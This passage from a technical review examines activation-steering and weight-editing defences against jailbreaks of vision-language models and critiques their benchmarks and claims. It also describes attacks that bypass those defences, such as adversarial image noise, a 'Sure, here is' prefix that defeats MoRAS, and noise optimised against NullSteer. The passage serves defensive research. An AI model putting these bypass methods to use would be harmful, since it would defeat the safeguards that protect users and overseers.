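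MMAligner, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the model's weights instead of editing activations as it runs. It takes d from text and reuses the earlier measure of how far a request lies inside the refusal boundary, δ = (h − s) · d − τ, with s and τ taken from safe image requests. Training alternates between two goals:

1. For unsafe image requests, minimise 0.5 log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 max(0, δ)². The first term pulls the activation across the boundary, and the second keeps it from going much further.
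2. For harmless image requests, keep each activation, and the average and spread of each batch, close to their original values.

The first term is a smooth penalty that isn't zero at the boundary, although Zhang and colleagues call it a hard lower bound. With these weights, the sum is smallest about 1.2 units inside the boundary.

The training set consists of 200 paired requests from MM-SafetyBench. To limit changes to the model, the researchers used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training with the boundary objective raised refusal of the remaining 772 unsafe requests from between 25% and 61% to at least 99% in all four models, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 requests reached 67% on average. On SaLAD, a separate benchmark of everyday hazards, the boundary objective raised refusal from 24% to 75%.

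Average scores on two tests of general ability, MMBench and MMStar, fell by less than 2%. The models refused at most 3.3% of harmless image requests, but all the reported rates are multiples of one in sixty, which suggests a very small test. Halving the weight of the second loss term lowered the average MMBench score from 70.7 to 63.8, but removing the term lowered it only to 68.4, and these two results are hard to reconcile.

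Because MMAligner changes the model's weights, it adds no computation when the model runs and is harder to switch off. After further training on 1,000 harmless conversations, models with MMAligner still refused 83% of the unsafe requests, compared with 44% for models protected by ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers present MMAligner as reactivating an existing safety mechanism without teaching the model anything new about safety, but the results don't establish that. Training can change how the layers before the boundary process images, so the model could have learned from the 200 examples to recognise harm it previously missed. Its success on SaLAD suggests that it didn't just memorise the examples, but either reactivation or new learning could explain that success.

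### Why the published results don't give a ranking

The five methods differ in what they need and in what they change:

| Method | Source of the direction | Unsafe image requests needed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | No safety direction | None | Last token, all layers, every request |
| ShiftDC | Captioned requests | Only as material for captions | The score along d, every request |
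| MARS | Text | None | One layer, only if the score is positive |
| SRT | Refused text minus answered image requests | 300 | One layer, every request |
| MMAligner | Text | 200 | The model's weights |

The main results for these defences measure different things. ShiftDC and MARS were scored mainly by searching for refusal phrases, whereas CMRM was scored by a language model judging safety. For MMAligner, the judge's instructions also count a response that only describes the image as a refusal. After training, LLaVA-NeXT answered a request about hidden cameras by describing the picture of a camera, which would count as a success under this rule but not under a search for refusal phrases.

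The MM-SafetyBench results for MARS and SRT don't show which defence is better, because the two groups used different scoring rules and possibly different images. D'Incà and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B failed to refuse 54% of requests without a defence and 15% with MARS. Xiao and colleagues found that the same model gave unsafe answers to 43% of requests without a defence and 23% with SRT.

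Zhang and colleagues tested CMRM and ShiftDC alongside MMAligner, but in altered forms. Their ShiftDC uses no captions. Instead, it moves every token by a fixed amount along the main direction in which text and image activations differ. This makes it resemble CMRM, and the two scored almost the same. Both ran at strength 2, the setting at which CMRM's designers had seen their models break down. The large losses of general ability that Zhang and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence about the original methods.

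Xiao and colleagues followed the original procedure more closely when they tested ShiftDC, and they still found problems in newer models. Gemma-3-12B's MME score fell from 2,111 to 1,479, so the correction can evidently damage another model's general ability even though it leaves LLaVA-1.5's intact.

### What the corrections reveal about a shared direction

MARS is the cleanest test of whether text and images share a safety direction, because it uses no unsafe images at any stage. Its refusal rates also roughly indicate how well the text direction separates safe from unsafe pictures after re-centring. If the model refuses roughly the pictures that score above zero, Qwen3-VL detects 78.5% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 2.2% of the safe ones. The AUC would then be about 0.98, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal spread. The same calculation gives 0.90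 for InternVL 3.5, the lowest of the five models. These are estimates, since a push doesn't always cause refusal and the models refused some pictures without one. The safe and unsafe pictures also differ in subject, so part of the separation may come from subject matter rather than harm.

The raw text direction would not have been enough. Molmo2 needed re-centring to tell safe pictures from unsafe ones at all, and choosing a suitable layer for three of the five models required the cross-dataset cosine. With the same direction, layer and coloured images, InternVL 3.5 refused 70% of unsafe pictures but only 12% of unsafe videos. SASA, a defence trained on multimodal safety data, made it refuse 77% of those videos, so the model could evidently detect harm that the text direction mostly missed.

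## What do defences do when one fixed direction is not enough?

Adding the same vector αd to every request makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, because the later layers respond to the vector whatever the request. Several multimodal defences therefore vary the vector with the request. They usually beat a fixed vector, but they would do so even if the model encoded harm along one direction, because choosing the right strength for each request works better than using one strength for all. Their advantage would count against linear encoding only if the fixed direction failed even with the best strength for each request.

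### Scaling the push by risk

MARS already switches its push off for requests that score as safe. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, adjust the strength gradually instead. Their method, MoRAS (Multimodal Risk-Adaptive Steering), has five steps:

1. Run the model on 50 harmful text requests. For each of the first three tokens of the answer, average the last-layer activations. These averages, μ₁ to μ₃, stand for a typical opening of a refusal.
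2. For a new request, have the model describe the image in one sentence. Add this caption and a safety instruction to the request.
3. Let the model produce three tokens in reply to the expanded request. Compare its word probabilities with those that μ₁ to μ₃ produce, using a cosine S in which each token counts 0.3 times as much as the one before.
4. Convert S into a risk score between 0 and 1, r = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − S₀))), where S₀ is the average of S over 100 calibration requests.
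5. Go back to the original request and steer the first three tokens of its answer at the last layer: h′ = h + r(μ − h).

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, S₀ is 0.712 and a is about 16, so a request with S = 0.5 gets a risk score of 0.03, and one with S = 0.9 gets 0.95. At r = 1, step 5 would replace the activation with the refusal average.

To test whether adjusting the strength helps, Park and colleagues fixed r at each of three values in turn and kept everything else the same. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on three benchmarks and the score on MM-Vet's harmless questions. SPA-VL contains harmful requests on many subjects, paired with pictures.

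| Strength r | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.2% | 59.3% | 40.1% | 30.5 |
| 0.25 | 38.1% | 56.4% | 38.1% | 30.1 |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 23.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Set by risk score | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 30.5 |

All the steered rows use the same rule for the vector, so this gain counts only against a uniform push.

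Steering also contributes less to safety than the table suggests. When the model answered the expanded request from step 2 without steering, attacks succeeded 7.1%, 2.8% and 3.5% of the time on the same benchmarks. The caption and the safety instruction therefore account for nearly all the protection, much as the caption does in ShiftDC. Steering transfers their effect to the original request, which brings the MM-Vet score back up from 28.6 to 30.5. Because steering acts at the last layer, it does little more than mix the word scores of the model's own answer with those of a refusal, so it reveals little about how the model encodes harm.

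Another comparison looks more like evidence against a fixed direction, but its result has another possible explanation. It tests the vector μ − h, which starts at each request's own activation h, against the difference in means μ − s, which starts at a fixed safe average s. At layer 14, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average over five benchmarks with μ − h and 29% with μ − s. (The published averages are higher, apparently because the sum of five results was divided by four.) If an image has displaced h from s, adding μ − h at full strength takes the activation to μ, while adding μ − s takes it to μ + (h − s), which keeps the displacement. So μ − h also corrects the modality shift, which could explain its advantage even if harm has the same direction in every request.

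MoRAS transfers well to other datasets. It works on several kinds of image attack, even though its refusal averages come from typed requests. Replacing the 50 requests or the calibration set with other collections changed each attack rate by less than 2 points. Over-refusal rose only from 4.0% to 7.2% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 27.7% on OR-Bench.

AutoSteer, an earlier defence, trains a probe to estimate risk and applies a learned steering matrix only if the estimate passes a threshold. When Park and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced the attack success rate from 47% to 8% on SPA-VL, but only from 59% to 55% on FigStep. It also made the model refuse 62% of XSTest's harmless prompts. This looks like the familiar failure of probes on new data, since the defence missed harmful requests written inside images and reacted to alarming words in harmless text. AutoSteer did much better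 on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, cutting the FigStep success rate from 22% to 2%. Park and colleagues, who were testing it against their own defence, used the original implementation unchanged only on that model, so their adaptations may partly explain the weak results elsewhere.

### Predicting a vector for each request

A safe answer isn't always a refusal. If someone asks how to hack a bank account, the model should decline, but if someone asks for medical advice, it might give general information and recommend a doctor. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, argue that one vector can't produce both behaviours, so they predict a separate vector for each request:

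1. Append a desirable reply to a training request, then an undesirable one, and record the last token's activation at layer 15 in each case. The difference is that request's steering vector z.
2. Record the activation c at the end of the request itself, at layer 30.
3. Train a small two-layer network g to predict z from c by minimising the average of |z − g(c)|².
4. For a new request, add αg(c) to the activation of every token that the model generates.

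New requests don't need example replies, because the network has learned what vector to expect.

The main safety test used LLaVA-1.5 and 1,531 requests from MM-SafetyBench, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The model should decline to help in nine scenarios and refer the user to a professional in the other three, which cover legal, financial and health advice. The unsafe score in the table is the share of answers that a safety classifier rates as unsafe, averaged over confidence thresholds of 0.5 and above.

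| Steering vector | Unsafe score | Answers recommending an expert | Answer quality, 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random | 0.183 | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| One mean vector, both kinds of reply | 0.161 | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| One mean vector, refusals only | 0.089 | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| Predicted for each request | 0.082 | 39.5% | 6.56 |

A single refusal vector prevented unsafe answers almost as well as the predicted vectors. The difference between 0.089 and 0.082 is about two of the roughly 306 test requests. The predicted vectors were better mainly at recommending experts, which the refusal vector wasn't built to do. The evidence for that advantage is also weak. All the percentages are multiples of 1/76, which suggests that only 76 requests were tested and that the lead over the mixed mean vector is probably five requests.

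These results are evidence against using one vector for two behaviours, but not against linear encoding, since each behaviour could still have its own fixed direction. Because the training data contains only two types of reply pair, the network might just classify each request by type and output one of two vectors. Comparing it with a classifier that switches between two mean vectors would test this. The safety results also come from a split of one dataset, so they don't show whether the network would predict useful vectors for requests from other sources.

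A fixed vector fails more completely in the second application, which asks whether an object is in a picture. The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. Each vector runs from the wrong answer to the right one, so the vectors for the two halves should point in roughly opposite directions and largely cancel when averaged. On one set of questions, the mean vector lowered accuracy slightly, from 84.1% to 83.5%, while the predicted vectors raised it to 87.7%. A fixed vector would fail even if the difference between "yes" and "no" were perfectly linear, because the required sign depends on the picture.

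### Steering within a subspace

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, object that averaging many activation differences mixes useful safety information with noise. Their defence for vision-language models keeps several dimensions:

1. Run a request with and without a safety prefix, a phrase such as "As an AI assistant". The difference between the two activations is the raw vector v.
2. Collect raw vectors from many harmful and harmless requests in advance. Use singular value decomposition to find the five directions that account for most of their combined squared length. The researchers call the space these directions span the safety subspace.
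3. Split v into its projection onto the subspace and a remainder. Amplify the projection and shrink the remainder to get the final vector w.
4. Have a small neural network estimate the probability p that the request is harmful, and steer the first 30 or so tokens of the answer with h′ = h + α₀(2p − 1)|h| w/|w|.

If p is 0.5, the activation does not change. If p is above 0.5, the activation moves towards safety, and if it is below, the activation moves the other way, which makes the model more willing to answer. In LLaVA-1.5, α₀ is 1, so when the classifier assigns a probability of 1 that a request is harmful, the activation shifts by a distance equal to its own length.

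Zeng and colleagues added the parts one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their test consisted of 40 requests for help with illegal activities, each in eight forms:

| Part added | Successful attacks, out of 320 | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every request | 68 | 9.2 |
| Prefix only if the classifier flags the request | 68 | 27.8 |
| Raw steering vector | 43 | 28.0 |
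| Subspace | 35 | 29.7 |
| Strength and sign set by the classifier | 19 | 29.8 |

The prefix prevented 133 attacks, the subspace another eight, and the variable strength another 16. The subspace does seem to help on harmless questions, where it raised the MM-Vet score by 1.7 points. But the raw vector already differs between requests, so this comparison doesn't show that five dimensions are better than one fixed direction.

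Five dimensions worked best, but the subspace describes how adding a prefix to the prompt changes activations, which includes changes in tone and format. The model therefore doesn't necessarily encode harm in five dimensions. Text models can have refusal cones of up to five dimensions, but researchers found those by optimising for refusal, so the matching number may be a coincidence. A subspace is still a linear encoding in the broader sense.

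The evidence of transfer is mixed. The classifier, trained on part of JailBreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks with pictures, separated the eight attack forms above from MM-Vet questions with an AUC of at least 0.99. But MM-Vet questions don't look dangerous, so this is about as easy as telling AdvBench from Alpaca. On five other scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, including fraud and hate speech, the full defence reduced successful attacks from 57% to 5%. These scenarios cover new subjects, but they come from the same benchmark as the 40 requests.

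### A dictionary of 15,000 concepts

DACO (Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control), by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, starts from ordinary concepts instead of examples of refusal:

1. Take about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database. For each one, find captioned photographs that match it and others that don't, over 400,000 in total. The difference between their average activations is the concept's vector.
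2. Have a larger multimodal model rate each concept as desirable or undesirable for safety.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder, starting from these vectors, to write activations as sums of features, h ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …
4. Label a feature as undesirable if it lies close to the average of the most undesirable concept vectors, and label desirable features in the same way.
5. For a new request, subtract c_i f_i for every undesirable feature i, and add a constant γ times each desirable feature.

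The amount DACO removes depends on the request, because c_i is large only if the activation contains a lot of feature i. The desirable part that DACO adds is the same vector for every request.

The main baseline adds fixed amounts of the desirable concept vectors and subtracts fixed amounts of the undesirable ones. This is equivalent to adding one fixed vector, their weighted sum, however many concepts are used. The table shows results without steering, with this fixed vector, and with DACO. The safety score counts a safe answer as 1, a controversial one as 0.5 and an unsafe one as 0. MMMU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with pictures.

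| Model | Safety score on JailBreakV-28K | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.54 → 0.68 → 0.84 | 55% → 44% → 52% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.20 → 0.56 → 0.80 | 35% → 29% → 33% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.65 → 0.85 → 0.97 | 66% → 53% → 62% |

DACO was safer and less damaging than the fixed vector in all three models. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with pictures that tend to trigger refusals, the over-refusal rate was 9% without steering, 18% with the fixed vector and 11% with DACO. The photographs used to build the dictionary are unrelated to the attack benchmarks, so these results are good evidence that directions fitted on everyday material can be useful for safety. However, the researchers examined the effect of two settings on JailBreakV-28K itself, which may slightly favour DACO on that benchmark.

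DACO's success fits linear encoding well, because the method represents an activation as a sum of directions, as the hypothesis does. DACO may not need many directions for harm, though. Luo and colleagues measure closeness in step 4 by cosine distance, and safety improved as they raised the limit from 0.05 to 0.11. If cosine distance means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, every feature labelled undesirable at the higher limit has a cosine of at least 0.89 with a single average direction. Most of DACO's benefit would then come from adjusting how much it removes from each request, rather than from the variety of its 15,000 concepts.

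### Leaving harmless activations alone

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents NullSteer, a method that aims to make the push zero for harmless requests by construction. It uses a matrix P that turns every harmless activation into zero and keeps whatever is at right angles to all of them.

Suppose the harmless activations are (2, 1) and (4, 2), which lie on one line through the origin. The matrix that removes this line has the rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives

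(0.2 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, −0.4 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (0, 0)

and (4, 2) also becomes zero. A harmful activation at (1, 3) becomes (−1, 2), the part of it that harmless activations don't have.

A second matrix M turns this remainder into a push towards refusal. If the desired push is (3, 4), M can have the rows (−0.6, 1.2) and (−0.8, 1.6), because these convert (−1, 2) into (3, 4). The complete rule is

h′ = h + λMPh

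With λ = 1, the harmful activation moves from (1, 3) to (4, 7), and the two harmless ones do not move. In practice, the researchers compute P from HHᵀ, where the columns of H are the harmless activations. They keep the eigenvectors of this matrix whose eigenvalues are close to zero, because harmless activations have almost no component along those directions. They then fit M by regression, with a penalty on large pushes.

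The formula restricts only what triggers the push, although Zhu and colleagues describe the change itself as confined to directions that harmless activations don't use. In the example, (3, 4) has a component along the line of harmless activations. P determines how strongly each request gets pushed, and M determines where it goes.

The guarantee also covers only the harmless activations used to compute P and their linear combinations. P maps a new harmless request at (2, 2) to (−0.4, 0.8), so the request gets a push of (1.2, 1.6), 40% as large as the harmful request's push. In the reported experiments, ability on harmless questions stops improving with about eight harmless activations. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, eight activations leave at least 5,112 dimensions open to steering, so most new harmless requests would probably have some component in those dimensions.

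NullSteer nevertheless had little effect on harmless requests. Scores on XSTest's safe prompts changed by less than 1 point in all three models tested. ASTRA, an earlier defence, fits directions on images with adversarial noise and removes the component along them. It has no null-space constraint, yet its XSTest scores were within half a point of NullSteer's, so the constraint may not be what prevented over-refusal.

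The main tests used images with noise optimised to make the model comply. With no limit on the noise, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on undefended MiniGPT-4, 16% with a fixed vector built from text refusals, 9% with ASTRA and 7% with NullSteer. The fixed vector came from different data than the other two defences, so its higher failure rate can't be attributed only to adding the same vector to every input.

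It isn't clear that NullSteer works by inducing refusal. Its loss includes a term meant to suppress harmful features, but the published form of that term rewards pushes that resemble those features. With this term but not the refusal term, attacks succeeded only 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% with the refusal term but not this one. Perhaps many disturbances of the right size would defeat attacks that rely on finely tuned noise.

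Zhu and colleagues also took a version fitted on noise attacks and tested it on MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a scene with written words. The attack success rate fell from 43% to 6% in MiniGPT-4, from 55% to 24% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 61% to 39% in Qwen2-VL. ASTRA's results on the same pictures were within 3 points of these. On jailbreaks without images, the rate fell to 8%, 14% and 29% in the same three models. The defence therefore transfers beyond noise attacks, though less well in Qwen2-VL.

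NullSteer is not evidence against linear encoding, because the change it makes is a linear function of the activation and it relies on harmless activations lying in a limited subspace, with harmful ones falling outside it. To the extent that the tests show an advantage over a fixed vector, it comes from shifting the activations for different requests by different amounts.

### Amplifying individual neurons

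SafeNexus, by Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, appears to abandon directions altogether. It looks for neurons inside the MLPs that matter for refusing harmful text, images and audio:

1. Run the model on 472 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones for each type of input.
2. Score each neuron by its average activation times the length of the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Keep the top 3% in each layer, separately for harmful and harmless requests.
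3. Remove the neurons on the harmless list from the harmful list.
4. Keep those that remain for all three types of input, and triple their activations whenever the model runs.

To check that these neurons matter, the researchers switched them off in Qwen and VITA, two models that accept audio as well as images. Across all input combinations in the Omni-Safe benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 29% to 45% in Qwen and from 28% to 47% in VITA. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised the rates by less than 2 percentage points. Scores on OmniBench, a test of general ability, hardly changed in either case. This is good evidence that the models use some of the same components to refuse harmful text, images and audio. A stronger control would be to switch off neurons that are just as active on harmful requests but that step 3 excludes.

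A neuron's effect on the residual stream is still a direction. If neuron i has activation a_i and output vector w_i, the MLP adds the sum of all the a_i w_i, apart from a constant. Tripling the chosen neurons therefore adds

2(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_k w_k)

where k is the number of neurons chosen. Each w_i is fixed, and the request determines only the amounts. Like DACO, SafeNexus thus steers along many fixed directions at once, and its success doesn't count against linear encoding.

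SafeNexus chose its neurons using harmful requests from Omni-Safe, so the other benchmarks are better tests of transfer. In Qwen, tripling these neurons reduced the rate of successful attacks from 30% to 14% on Lingua-Safe, which includes images, and from 40% to 10% on the audio benchmark JALM. SARSteer, a defence that pushes along predefined safety directions, reduced the rates to 17% and 11%, respectively. On Omni-Safe requests with images, the rate was 12% with SafeNexus and 22% with SARSteer. SafeNexus's advantage over steering with directions was therefore largest on the benchmark used to choose its neurons, and small on the other two.

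### Rewording and adaptive attacks

In a September 2026 study, Park and colleagues found steering defences less robust to reworded requests than standard benchmarks suggest. When they added an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is" to MM-SafetyBench requests, the attack success rate with MoRAS rose from 2.6% to 28.9%. Without a defence, it rose only from 40.1% to 44.2%. MoRAS estimates risk from the first three tokens of the model's answer, so an instruction that dictates those tokens probably lowers the estimate. The six other defences in the same test, including AutoSteer and ASTRA, did worse, with attack success rates between 31% and 42%.

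Attackers who know the defence can also optimise against it. Zhu and colleagues created image noise for MiniGPT-4 using full knowledge of NullSteer's matrices and steering strength. At the same noise limit, these attacks succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 14% for noise made without that knowledge and 49% with no defence.
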